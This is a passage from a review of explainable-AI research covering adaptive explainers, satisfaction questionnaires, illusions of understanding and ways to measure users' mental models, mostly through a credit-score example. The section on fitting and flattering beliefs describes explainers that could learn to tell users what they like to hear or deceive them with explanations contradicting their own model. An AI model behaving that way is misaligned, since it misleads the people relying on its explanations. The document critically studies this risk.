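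The testing was a heavy burden on participants. Those who finished made 72 predictions, including the test at the start, to see five explanations. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) moves much of this work away from the eventual user. In its task, people judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The researchers collected people's decisions about 60% of their 4,520 texts, together with candidate explanations, to train a simulator of human decisions. They set aside another 25% for reinforcement learning and the last 15% for a randomised experiment with people. A simulator can stand in for people during training, but tracking one person's changing beliefs still requires evidence about that person.

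### SNAPE and its trials

Users also give evidence of their understanding without a test, by nodding, frowning or asking a question. The explainer in *SNAPE* (Robrecht and Kopp, 2023) uses these reactions to update a partner model, an estimate of what the user understands and of other relevant characteristics. It plans each utterance from the current estimate, so it cannot plan the whole explanation in advance.

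*SNAPE-PM* (Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp, 2025) describes a later version that explains the board game Quarto. The software estimates how well the user has understood each fact about the game, as well as the user's experience with games, mental load, attention and willingness to speak up. Users can click a happy or unhappy face or type a question. Happy faces raise the estimate of experience, while slow typing and many deletions raise the estimate of mental load. The software then decides whether to give a new fact, say more about an old one or answer a question, and how to phrase it.

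A new fact can come as a plain statement or as a comparison with another game, such as chess. With e for the user's estimated experience, from 0 to 1, the expected understanding of a simple fact is:

- plain statement: 0.5 × (1 + 0.5e)
- comparison: 0.5 × (1 + e²)

For a beginner with e = 0.3, the plain statement is better, with a value of 0.575 against 0.545 for the comparison. For an experienced player with e = 0.8, the comparison is better, with 0.82 against 0.70. The two are equal at e = 0.5. These formulas rest on the designers' assumptions about which explanations help which users, and an explainer built on wrong assumptions would adapt in the wrong direction.

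Robrecht and colleagues first ran the software with simulated users. The explanation took 135 turns on average when the simulated user gave mostly positive feedback and 482 when the feedback was mostly negative. The software clearly adapts to feedback, but the simulation could not test whether this improves understanding, because simulated users have none.

Trials with people have had mixed results. *A Study on the Benefits and Drawbacks of Adaptivity in AI-generated Explanations* (Robrecht, Rothgänger and Kopp, 2023) compared the original SNAPE, which adapts continuously, with a version whose adaptation was static and one that did not adapt. Both kinds of adaptation improved general understanding of the subject, but only continuous adaptation significantly improved deep understanding.

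*Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026) recounts those results and reports a test of the newer version on 199 people in three groups. The first group read a fixed explanation that stated each fact once, and they could not give feedback. For the second, the software updated only its estimate of what the user knew. For the third, it also updated the four characteristics. Everyone then took a 32-item test about Quarto.

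| | Fixed | Adapted to knowledge only | Fully adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of turns | 80 | 147 | 146 |
| General understanding, compared with fixed | – | No significant difference (p = 0.194) | Higher (p = 0.028) |
| Deep understanding, compared with fixed | – | No significant difference (p = 0.238) | Higher (p = 0.036) |
| Rated consistency, compared with fixed | – | Lower | Lower |
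| Rated control, compared with fixed | – | Higher | Higher |

The fully adaptive explanation did better than the fixed one, which supports adapting explanations to the user. It did not do significantly better than the version that adapted only to the user's knowledge, so the trial gives little reason to think the four extra characteristics helped. The paper argues that these characteristics let the software keep explanations shorter, but the two adaptive versions took almost the same number of turns.

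Length is a more serious problem for the comparison. The adaptive explanations repeated facts, added examples and took nearly twice as many turns, so people may have learned more simply because they heard more. A fixed explanation with the same repetitions and examples would have been a fairer baseline.

Users didn't notice the benefit. They rated their satisfaction and their own understanding no higher than for the fixed explanation, and found the fully adaptive one less structured and less relevant. Sometimes the software recognised a question correctly but delayed the answer because it classed the user as not ready for it. This may have been sensible teaching, but to the user it looked as if the software had ignored the question.

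Both trials are limited evidence about explainable AI because a board game's rules are short, settled and fully known to the explainer. Evidence from other systems is also mixed. According to *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024), earlier research found that adaptive explanations do not consistently improve understanding more than non-adaptive ones.

SNAPE's evidence about users has a weakness too. Users click the happy face when they think they understand, or to be polite. A user who is confident but mistaken would click it, and the software would then move on and treat them as more experienced, even though this user most needs a correction.

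### Whether one good document would do

Critics can also dispute the claim that no fixed explanation suits everyone, because a fixed document can serve different readers if it starts with a short answer and lets them open further detail. *I don't know anything about laptops!* (2026), a study of online product advisors that adapt to shoppers' knowledge, suggests a similar design for future research, in which every shopper sees one concise sentence and can expand notes for the rest. In the credit score example, the four statements of the rule would correct both A and B without a partner model, and C would need only a few seconds to read them.

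Layers work less well when a system has too many inputs to read about, and when readers don't know what they are missing. User A has no reason to open a note about accounts, because A thinks accounts don't matter. The refused applicant never looked for the ICE curve. Letting users choose their own explanations has the same weakness. An adaptive system can raise a subject the user would not have thought of, if it has evidence of the misunderstanding.

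The case for adapting to users as they learn is stronger when they infer one input from another, as they often do with real data about people. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026) is a theoretical analysis of an AI system that helps a person decide by recommending which features of a case to look at. Earlier research had proved that an unchanging policy is optimal, even for people who are learning, if the features are unrelated. The new analysis shows that this result does not hold when features are correlated, because people then use the features they have seen to guess the ones they have not, and their guesses change with experience. For example, a loan officer who has learned that long payment records usually go with many accounts will fill in a missing figure differently from a newcomer.

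For designers, this means an adaptive explanation has to do better than a well-organised document, which is harder than improving on a single reading of the facts. Such a document costs far less to build and carries no risk of misjudging the reader.

### Different explanations for the same decision

Adaptation means that two applicants with identical files can hear different reasons for the same refusal. Suppose user D knows the rule about accounts but ignores the payment record, and so expects 50 − 15 = 35 points. To explain the actual score of 27, the software tells D about the payment record and A about the rule on accounts. If its estimates of what each user knows are right, both now know why the score is 27. Chakraborti and colleagues compare this kind of selection to the way doctors give patients less detail than they give other doctors.

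If the estimates are wrong, the difference becomes unfair. An applicant the software mistakes for D hears only about a record that takes years to build, and never learns that closing three accounts would bring approval. The same risk arises when software sorts people by expertise. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) describes an assistant that gives basic, step-by-step explanations without advanced jargon to users it judges to be novices, and deeper subject knowledge to those it judges to be experts. An expert it misjudges gets the simpler version and may not know that another exists.

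Software may also adapt better to some groups than to others. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) used language models to rewrite explanations of task plans for different kinds of reader, then asked participants which reader each version was for. In a farming example, participants recognised 90% of the explanations for AI experts but only 23% of those for non-experts. This suggests that the versions for non-experts were less clearly fitted to their needs, though a test of recognition can't show whether non-experts understood less.

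A lender could reduce the unfairness by giving every applicant the same full statement of reasons and offering the adapted explanation in addition. Applicants could then compare their cases or contest a decision on equal terms. They would have more to read than with the adapted explanation alone, but that seems a minor drawback for a decision about someone's credit.

### Fitting beliefs and flattering them

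An explainer that starts from the user's beliefs may leave those beliefs alone because the user likes them. Model reconciliation guards against this by requiring every edit to agree with the system's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues note that without this requirement, a planner could deceive people with explanations that contradict its own model. They think this raises serious ethical concerns, but they also consider white lies an interesting subject for research.

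An explainer can say only true things and still flatter the user by leaving things out. User B likes having many accounts. A lender could truthfully tell B that another three years and three months of on-time payments would bring approval, without mentioning accounts, and B would keep the mistaken belief about them. The completeness requirement rules this out as an explanation of the refusal, because B's model would still predict 57 points. But the requirement does not require correcting false beliefs that happen to give the right answer, such as the loan officer's.

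Software that learns how to explain has neither safeguard unless its designers build one in. If they reward it for satisfying users, it may learn to tell people what they like to hear. Yeung and colleagues used satisfaction only to choose between prototypes and saliency maps, and used test answers to choose what to explain. The 2026 research on judging texts leaves the verdict out of its explanations because people tend to move towards a verdict they have read.

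A good way to test whether explanations merely flatter users is to check whether users can still tell when the system is wrong. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) uses an assistant that sometimes gives bad advice. When it does, its explanation includes a clue that the advice is wrong, such as a mention of the weather. The researchers ask whether people make fewer mistakes when the assistant adapts its explanations to them. If adaptation only makes the explanations more agreeable, people will keep accepting the bad advice.

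## What explanation satisfaction measures and what it misses

Whether software should learn from users' satisfaction ratings depends on what those ratings measure. *Measures for explainable AI*, by Robert Hoffman, Shane Mueller, Gary Klein and Jordan Litman, defines explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users "feel that they sufficiently understand" the AI system being explained. The researchers warn that people may report satisfaction when their understanding is "piecemeal or flawed".

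Explanation satisfaction is distinct from explanation goodness, which is judged without involving users. To assess goodness, researchers who did not create the explanation answer yes or no to a checklist of seven statements, for example that it is sufficiently detailed. Users rate their satisfaction later, after working with the system. An explanation can pass every item on the checklist and still leave users dissatisfied, because they have their own goals and gaps in knowledge.

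### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Researchers measure satisfaction by asking users to rate their agreement with seven statements about the explanation, from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). They also still use an eight-statement version from the 2018 paper *Metrics for Explainable AI*.

Suppose two refused applicants see the same feature-importance chart, with −8 for years and −15 for accounts. Applicant E concludes that accounts are bad and plans to close all six. Applicant F notices that the chart doesn't show whether six accounts are too many or too few. They might give these ratings:

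| Statement about the explanation | Similar item in the goodness checklist | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| From it, I know how the system works | Yes | 5 | 2 |
| It is satisfying | Yes | 4 | 3 |
| It has sufficient detail | Yes | 4 | 2 |
| It seems complete | Yes | 4 | 1 |
| It tells me how to use the system | Yes | 4 | 2 |
| It is useful to my goals | No | 5 | 2 |
| It shows me how accurate the system is | Yes | 2 | 2 |
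| It lets me judge when to trust the system (2018 version only) | Yes | 4 | 2 |

On the seven-statement version, E's ratings total 28 and F's total 14, for averages of 4 and 2. Adding the eighth statement changes neither average. F understood the chart better, but E's average satisfaction rating is twice as high, and E is about to close six accounts unnecessarily. Both answered honestly, so more careful scoring would not reveal the problem.

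The checklist has a close match for every statement except the one about the user's goals. Goodness and satisfaction therefore differ mainly in who answers and when, which makes the checklist a weaker independent check than it may seem. A researcher who ticks "yes" for "helps me understand" is reporting a personal reaction, just as a user would. Someone who knows a lot about AI may also find an explanation clearer than its users will.

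### How the designers tested the scale

Before using the scale, its designers gave nine candidate statements to 35 people at a DARPA meeting on explainable AI, most of them computer scientists or other researchers. The raters marked each statement as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary.

The content validity ratio, which the psychologist C. H. Lawshe introduced in 1975, turns such votes into a number. If n of N experts call an item essential, the ratio is:

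content validity ratio = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

The result is −1 if no expert calls the item essential, 0 if exactly half do, and 1 if all do. If 12 of 15 experts call it essential, the result is (12 − 7.5) / 7.5 = 0.6.

The scale's designers counted "useful" votes together with "essential" ones, which made the test much easier to pass. If six of the 15 experts call a statement essential, six call it useful and three call it unnecessary, Lawshe's ratio is (6 − 7.5) / 7.5 = −0.2, but the designers' method gives (12 − 7.5) / 7.5 = 0.6. Even with this method, the average ratios for different groups of raters ranged only from 0.43 to 0.60, and *Metrics for Explainable AI* cites 0.50 as the minimum for an average. The designers considered this reasonably high agreement. They dropped a statement about irrelevant details because many raters found it confusing.

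They also checked whether people's answers to the statements rise and fall together. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, with values above 0.7 commonly accepted. The designers reported 0.86. For the eight-statement version, *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.74, and *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.75. These values are acceptable, but they would also arise if people formed one overall impression and rated every statement accordingly.

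Finally, eight volunteers rated good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30, a large difference but not statistically significant with so few people. Eight statements worth at most five points each can't total 42.75, so the volunteers may have rated all nine. The test was also easy because the bad explanations were sparse and included mistakes and irrelevant details, whereas the explanations most likely to mislead people are fluent and seem relevant.

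### Related questionnaires

Holzinger and colleagues proposed the System Causability Scale in 2020, adapting it from a 1996 questionnaire on the usability of industrial systems. Its ten items cover matters such as an explanation's detail, completeness and timeliness. *Measures for explainable AI* describes the scale as covering both goodness and satisfaction. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* that both the scale and the 1996 questionnaire put brevity ahead of validity.

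Rossberg and colleagues developed scales, tested on 1,440 participants, that also measure how well people think they understand, but only for a model's inputs. Someone who is refused a loan, for example, will know what "income" means but may not know what the lender means by "character".

The curiosity checklist instead records why users want an explanation. Whenever they ask for one, they tick their reasons from a list of six. They may want to know what the AI will do next or why it didn't make some other decision, or they may be surprised and want to know what they missed. Their answers can help a designer choose which kind of explanation to show.

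### What makes people satisfied

Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, examined how people's overall satisfaction with an explanation relates to their ratings of its specific qualities. After excluding ten people for poor-quality answers, they analysed responses from 196 participants, who rated 30 counterfactual explanations on overall satisfaction and seven qualities. One explanation told a woman with a high-school education and a below-average salary that she would need a bachelor's degree to earn above average.

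Feasibility (whether the suggested change was realistic) and trust (the belief that the change would bring the promised result) mattered most. With the other ratings held equal, an extra point on either went with about 0.36 of a point more satisfaction on a six-point scale. The figure for completeness was 0.17, and those for consistency, fairness, complexity and understandability were between −0.07 and 0.08. The seven qualities together accounted for 76% of the variation in satisfaction. Without feasibility and trust, the other five still accounted for 58%, because people who rated an explanation highly on one quality tended to do so on most of the others.

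Some of the small figures are easy to misread. Participants rated understandability only by whether they had understood the wording, and most of them had, so the −0.07 does not mean that clear explanations lower satisfaction. Domnich and colleagues conclude from the results for complexity that extra detail need not make people less satisfied. However, the complexity scale ran from "too simple" to "too complex", with the ideal in the middle. Satisfied people mostly chose the middle, and a linear weight cannot capture that pattern.

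Feasibility and trust are both impressions, and people can have a good impression of a false explanation. Suppose a faulty explainer tells the refused applicant to close two accounts when approval requires closing three. The applicant might well prefer this to the correct advice, because it is easier to follow and sounds just as believable, but the lender would refuse again. The participants in the analysis had no working model to test the suggestions on, so they could not have discovered such a mistake.

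Earlier experiments, which Domnich and colleagues review, confirm that an explanation can improve either satisfaction or understanding without improving the other. Van der Waa and colleagues found that counterfactual explanations increased satisfaction and trust but did not significantly improve people's predictions compared with simpler approaches. Wang and Yin found that counterfactuals improved people's predictions without reliably increasing their confidence or trust.

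### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to overrate their own understanding, which makes satisfaction a less reliable guide to it. The illusion of explanatory depth is the belief that one understands a mechanism better than one does. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated it in 2002 with a procedure that *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items such as zips and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step account of how the item works, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Then they rated their understanding again.

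People rated their own understanding lower after trying to give an explanation. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later researchers have also found this illusion of understanding in experts and children.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, list four likely reasons why people think they understand a system better than they do. People overestimate how much they will remember of what they have seen. They mistake being able to name a system's parts for knowing how the parts work together. They have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would contain, and they rarely have to give one. Feature importance may encourage the second mistake, because it names the inputs and gives each a number without showing how they interact.

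The phrase "how it works" is also ambiguous in ordinary language. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a wireless speaker who asks, "How does this work?" That person wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. Users who agree that they "know how the system works" may likewise mean only that they know how to operate it.

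Chromik and colleagues tested whether AI explanations produce the illusion. Participants played private lenders on a fictional website, where a model of 100 decision trees estimated each borrower's risk of default from seven inputs. They saw a table of 16 loan requests with SHAP values. Red cells marked inputs that raised the estimated risk, and blue cells marked inputs that lowered it. Participants could also load other requests or try out an invented borrower. Forty people took part by video with a moderator, and 107 others did so online on their own. At each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

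| When participants rated their understanding | Moderated | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing estimates without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how they did | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The moderated participants got an average of 2.85 of the eight predictions right and the online participants 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Both groups had learned something from the explanations, but much less than their ratings suggested. A rating of 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the inputs.

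Writing an explanation was enough to lower the ratings of participants who had a moderator, as it had been for Rozenblit and Keil's participants. The online participants mostly kept their ratings until they saw their results. They spent an average of 3.8 minutes exploring the explanations, compared with 9.8 minutes in the moderated sessions, and Chromik and colleagues think they relied more on quick impressions. Asking a hurried user to "explain it in your own words" may therefore have little effect.

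The experiment doesn't show that the explanations caused the illusion. Online participants rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any explanations, and the explanations added only 0.42. Nobody took the test without seeing explanations first, so it is unclear how much of the overconfidence came from them. The final drop may also partly reflect disappointment with a low score. Still, a researcher who asked for ratings only once, right after the explanations, would have recorded a modest success and missed how little people could predict.

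*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people sometimes count what they can easily look up or get from an AI as something they already know. If so, the problem may grow, because easier access to answers will make people feel they understand more than they do.

### Explanations with no content

A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but gives the user no new information. The name comes from a 1978 study by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, in which people accepted uninformative excuses for small inconveniences. For example, a lender might tell the refused applicant, "Your score reflects your payment record and your accounts," which is true, polite and relevant but gives the applicant nothing to act on.

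*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes an experiment by Eiband and colleagues (2019) with a system that recommended healthy choices. Real explanations made users trust the system more, but placebic explanations had the same effect. The experiment measured trust rather than satisfaction, so Shymanski and colleagues set out to compare satisfaction with performance.

They asked 189 people in the United States to choose the age at which invented people should start drawing Social Security, the American state pension. The best age depends on marital status, life span and the size of each person's benefit. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each. A third got no explanation, and a third got a placebic one, for example that starting at 70 gave this person the most in the long run. The others got what the researchers call an actionable explanation,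 for example that this person would live long and so should start later to get higher monthly payments. Everyone then took a test of ten new cases without help, earning a larger bonus the closer their answers were to the best age.

| | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in practice (years) | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Average error in the test (years) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

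People given actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors in the test than people given placebic ones (p = 0.0025) and earned higher bonuses. They also earned significantly higher bonuses than people given no explanation (p = 0.036), but the difference in error was not significant (p = 0.073). Placebic explanations gave no advantage over no explanation.

Despite these differences, the placebic and actionable groups were about equally satisfied with the AI assistant, and a statistical test ruled out a gap of more than half a point on the seven-point scale. Satisfaction with the assistant was also almost unrelated to how well people did in the test (a correlation with error of −0.07). People who were more satisfied with the practice session tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.39), but this may be because people who found the task easy enjoyed practising more.

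The experiment is weaker evidence against the Explanation Satisfaction Scale than it may appear, because Shymanski and colleagues used their own statements rather than the scale's. Two of the three statements about the assistant concerned enjoyment, and none covered detail or completeness, where a placebic explanation is most obviously lacking. Participants also rated whether the explanations had helped them understand. These ratings were slightly higher for the actionable explanations, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.091), and the researchers could not show that the two groups' ratings were equivalent either. A questionnaire with direct questions about content might better expose an empty explanation. The explanations also taught people about pensions rather than about how an AI model behaves.

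Empty explanations do not fool everyone. In an image-recognition study cited by Shymanski and colleagues, Nourani and colleagues (2019) found that people's confidence depended on whether the highlighted parts of a picture were meaningful. People can see whether a highlight falls on the right object, but few know enough about pension rules to notice when an explanation leaves them out. Satisfaction is probably least reliable among users who know least about the subject, and they are often the ones who most need an explanation.

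### Why satisfaction is still worth measuring

Satisfaction is still worth measuring, partly because nobody has to read an explanation outside an experiment. *Measures for explainable AI* lists several ways explanations can suppress curiosity, such as overwhelming people with detail, leaving too many loose ends, making it hard to ask questions, or making people self-conscious about how little they know. Users who react this way are likely to stop asking, and then even an accurate explanation can't help them. A test of understanding would show that they had learned little, but it wouldn't show that they had given up.

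Low ratings can also reveal needs that the designer overlooked. Abarca and colleagues gave the eight-statement scale to ten novices and ten experts who had used a no-code program for building machine-learning models. The typical participant strongly agreed that the explanations were useful and showed how accurate the model was. The experts were more critical of the level of detail and the completeness, although the overall difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.082). With only 20 participants, this is only a hint that the designer should look at detail and completeness next.

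An average score can hide such hints. Newen and colleagues had 196 people judge image classifiers. About half saw only accuracy percentages, and the rest also saw a coloured map of the images the classifier was unsure about. Average satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.248), but the written comments were more helpful. Some people liked the map, others said its background colours confused them, and some asked for a video tutorial or a simpler version for lay users. A designer can act on each of these comments, so it makes sense to report the score for each statement on the scale and to add an open question.

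Measuring satisfaction is most useful alongside a test of understanding. If users pass the test but are dissatisfied, the content is probably sound and the presentation needs work. The explainer for the board game Quarto is a mild example, since its adaptive version taught people more but didn't satisfy them more. If users are satisfied but fail the test, as applicant E would, the explanation has harmed them, because they have no reason to look further and may start to over-rely on the system.

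Ratings also depend on when researchers ask for them. Chromik and colleagues' participants gave more realistic ratings after seeing their test results, and most said the procedure had helped them judge their own understanding. But these later ratings also reflect what the test taught them. Researchers who want to know how people feel after an ordinary explanation therefore need to ask before the test, and again afterwards to see how much of that feeling remains.

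## How to measure whether a mental model fits the system

Researchers cannot observe a mental model directly. Applicant E, who concluded from the −15 that accounts are bad, would not think to mention this belief and would agree that the explanation was clear. Researchers can instead get users to express their model and compare it with the system, or give them tasks that are hard to do well with a wrong model.

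### Getting users to express their model

*Measures for explainable AI* lists eleven methods for eliciting mental models, or getting people to express what they believe about a system. Six of them show how much the methods vary.

| Method | What the user does | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think-aloud | Talks while working with the system | Gives rich information | Takes a long time to transcribe and analyse |
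| Teach-back | Explains the system in their own words | Gives rich information and helps the user learn | People overestimate what they understand, and answers take time to analyse |
| Diagramming | Draws the parts and how they affect one another | Can show the whole model, with any kind of relation | Takes the user a long time |
| Card sorting | Groups cards that name concepts | Shows which concepts the user connects | Gives sparse data, only about similarity |
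| Finding planted errors | Looks for mistakes in an explanation | Helps users discover their own oversimplifications | Researchers must build in the mistakes, and users may explain them away |
| ShadowBox Lite | Lists what is good and bad about an explanation, then sees an expert's list | Quick | May miss much of the model |

Only some of these methods would expose E's mistake. If E sorted cards for "open accounts", "payment record", "eye colour" and "credit score", E would correctly group accounts with the score, but this would not reveal E's belief that accounts can only lower the score. A diagram with arrows marked "raises" and "lowers" would reveal it. So would a planted error such as "each account below three adds five points", because E would probably accept it.

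Block and Ragan's *Micro-entries* cites evidence that people stop thinking aloud when a task becomes mentally demanding, which is often when a researcher most wants to hear from them. Interviews afterwards avoid this problem but depend on memory, and people forget details or overgeneralise.

### Counting what users get right

Researchers usually compare a user's account with an expert's by breaking both into propositions, each of which links concepts through a relation. *Measures for explainable AI* illustrates this with an expert's explanation of cruise control. A magnet sits on the drive shaft, so a control unit can sense the shaft turning and work out the car's speed. The unit also controls an electric motor connected to the accelerator, and the system adjusts the engine speed until the driver disengages it. This explanation has ten concepts (such as the car's speed), seven relations (such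 as "mounted on") and six propositions (such as "the control unit calculates the car's speed").

The participant in the example approved of two points: cruise control has to know the car's speed, and it has to control the throttle or accelerator. If a coder accepts both as matches, the participant has reproduced two of the six propositions, or 33%. A stricter coder might reject the second because it leaves out the motor, lowering the share to 17%. Researchers who use this method should therefore have two people code the answers separately and report how often they agree.

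The percentage also depends on the denominator. Dividing the number of matching propositions by the total in the expert's model measures how complete the user's model is, while dividing by the total in the user's model measures how correct it is. A user who mentions only that the unit calculates the car's speed has a model that is 17% complete and 100% correct.

Neither share accounts for how important each proposition is. A driver who can recite all six may not know that basic cruise control won't brake for the car ahead, which matters much more on the road than the magnet does. Researchers need to decide what users should know before measuring their knowledge.

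*How to Answer Why* proposes a more structured method that also identifies what is wrong with a user's model. It distinguishes three kinds of mismatch. The model can lack a relevant element, as when User A thinks accounts don't matter to the credit score. It can include an irrelevant element, as when a loan officer thinks the score reflects a recent job loss. Or it can have the right elements but relate them wrongly, as when User B thinks extra accounts add points.

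In the proposed procedure, participants see patient profiles with diagnoses from a mock AI whose rules the researchers wrote. They then reconstruct the rules by choosing from lists. For example, they might say that fatigue makes a diabetes diagnosis more likely when a patient's blood glucose is above a certain level. Researchers count the correct elements, missing elements and correct relations before and after an explanation, and treat the change as the explanation's effect. The lists make answers easy to score but give hints, since a participant who had never thought of fatigue will see it there. Researchers must know the system's rules to count matches, so the method does not transfer easily to a neural network.

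### Prediction tasks and the choice of cases

In a prediction task, users say what the system will output for given cases. The task is quick to run and score, but the result depends heavily on which cases are used. Suppose a researcher tests two users on four credit applicants. User A ignores accounts, and user D ignores the payment record.

| Applicant | Actual result | A's prediction | D's prediction |
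|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years, 3 accounts | 50, approved | 50, approved | 50, approved |
| 3 years, 6 accounts | 27, refused | 42, approved | 35, refused |
| 2 years, 3 accounts | 38, refused | 38, refused | 50, approved |
| 6 years, 5 accounts | 44, approved | 54, approved | 40, approved |
| Correct decisions | | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Both users score 75%, although each misses a different half of the rule. The researcher could give A any score from 0 to 100% by choosing different cases. If every applicant had three accounts, A would get every decision right. If the applicants had 3 years and 6 accounts, 4 years and 5 accounts, 5 years and 6 accounts, and 5 years and no accounts, A would get every decision wrong, because A expects the lender to approve all four and the lender refuses them.

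A good test therefore includes cases where the likely mistakes lead to different predictions. Asking for the score as well as the decision also helps, because A's score for the applicant with 6 years and 5 accounts is 10 points too high even though the decision is right. *Measures for explainable AI* recommends that users also rate their confidence and explain each prediction.

Test cases can also be too hard to be informative. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* reports an initial trial in which 80 computer science students had to predict a model's output from medical measurements. The students struggled to remember numerical thresholds, and randomly chosen test cases were too unlike the explained ones for students to apply what they had learned. The main study switched to predicting whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, with mostly non-numerical inputs.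 During the learning phase, each test case was a slightly altered version of the case participants had just studied. These changes made the task manageable, but success on near-copies is weaker evidence that someone understands the model as a whole.

The same study included a made-up input, "Work Life Balance", which had no effect on the model's output. The researchers used it as an attention check and excluded participants who gave it as a reason for their final predictions. But some of those participants may have paid attention and misunderstood the model. Excluding them could remove people with poor mental models and make participants' overall understanding look better than it was.

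Researchers distinguish two forms of prediction task. In forward simulation, users predict the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and its output, then predict what the system will do when the input changes. Researchers now also use counterfactual simulation to test language models. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses it to compare how well a model's own stated reasons and feature importance put into words help to predict the model's behaviour.

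*Conversational Explanations* (2025) tests understanding without asking for predictions. Participants see three image classifiers that make the same decisions on five images but have different explanations, and choose the one they think will be most accurate on new images. The researchers selected images on which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable explanations, so the test shows whether people can recognise a sensible explanation. It leaves out cases where a classifier is right for reasons that look odd to a person.

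### What users could predict beforehand

People can often predict a system's output without any explanation. Someone who has never seen the credit score but assumes that lenders care about late payments would do as well as A on the four applicants. If this person read an explanation, learned nothing from it and then scored 75% on the test, a researcher who hadn't tested them beforehand might credit the explanation for the score.

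Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, addressed this by also testing participants before they saw any explanations. The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The models predicted whether film reviews were positive or whether people earned more than $50,000. In the forward version of the test, students studied 16 examples of a model's predictions without explanations, then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and made their predictions again.

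The design had three other safeguards:

- The test cases differed from the explained ones, because an explanation can give away the answer for its own case.
- The model was right on some cases and wrong on others in balanced numbers, so students couldn't succeed by giving the true answer instead of the model's.
- Students had to predict every case, so an explanation that applied to only a few cases gained no advantage.

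Before seeing explanations, students correctly predicted 71% of the income model's outputs and 63% of the review model's. LIME, a feature-importance method, improved predictions of the income model by 11 percentage points (p = 0.014). A method that showed a similar typical case improved counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points (p = 0.032). No other change was statistically significant. A combination of four kinds of explanation raised accuracy on the income model by only 0.3 points, although students rated it among the best. Students' ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped with counterfactual simulation.

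Even the two positive results are uncertain. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons by dividing the same answers in two ways, and at the usual 5% threshold about one would be significant by chance if no explanation worked. Students also saw the examples a second time when the explanations appeared, so some of the gain could come from extra study. A group that studied the examples twice without explanations would have shown whether it did. Still, the near-zero change for the combined explanation suggests that a second look alone did little.

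*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* used the first test differently, to check that its two groups started with similar intuitions. They did (p = 0.27 on average), which made it easier to attribute a later difference to the form of explanation. The final test repeated the first test's cases. This keeps the difficulty constant, but people may remember their earlier answers and stick to them.

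### Allowing for difficulty and near misses

A simple count gives the same credit for an easy prediction as for a hard one. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each person. In its one-parameter form, the probability of a correct answer is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

If a user's ability equals a case's difficulty, the user has a 50% chance of getting it right. A user with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance on a case with a difficulty of −1, but only 27% on a case with a difficulty of 2. The model helps most when people are given different cases, because a person who gets three hard cases right then scores higher than one who gets three easy cases right. When everyone is given the same cases, the model ranks people exactly as a count of their correct answers would.

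The one-parameter formula also assumes that nobody succeeds by guessing. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) describes a fuller version with three parameters per question: its difficulty, how sharply it separates people of different ability, and the chance of guessing correctly. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* used the one-parameter version for a task with only two answers, above or below $50,000. For a user whose ability is 2 below a case's difficulty, the formula gives a 12% chance of success, but a coin toss would give 50%, so the formula's estimates for the weakest users need caution.

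Partial credit also matters when users have to name the most important inputs. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a measure from research on search engines, compares a user's ordered list with the best possible one. Suppose a model has 11 inputs. The most important is worth 11 points, the next 10, and so on down to 1. The measure divides the points for each choice by log₂(position + 1), which is 1 for the user's first choice, 1.585 for the second and 2 for the third.

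A user who names the inputs ranked 1, 4 and 2, in that order, scores:

- user's total: 11 + 8/1.585 + 10/2 = 21.05
- best possible total: 11 + 10/1.585 + 9/2 = 21.81
- nDCG: 21.05 / 21.81 = 0.97

This score is almost perfect, but random lists also score well. A randomly chosen input is worth 6 points on average, so random lists average 12.79 / 21.81 = 0.59. Even a list of the three least important inputs scores at least 0.17. Some versions of nDCG, in which points roughly double with each rank, would give the same user 0.92 and random lists an average of 0.27. A reader can't interpret an nDCG of 0.7 without knowing how points are assigned and what random guessing would score.

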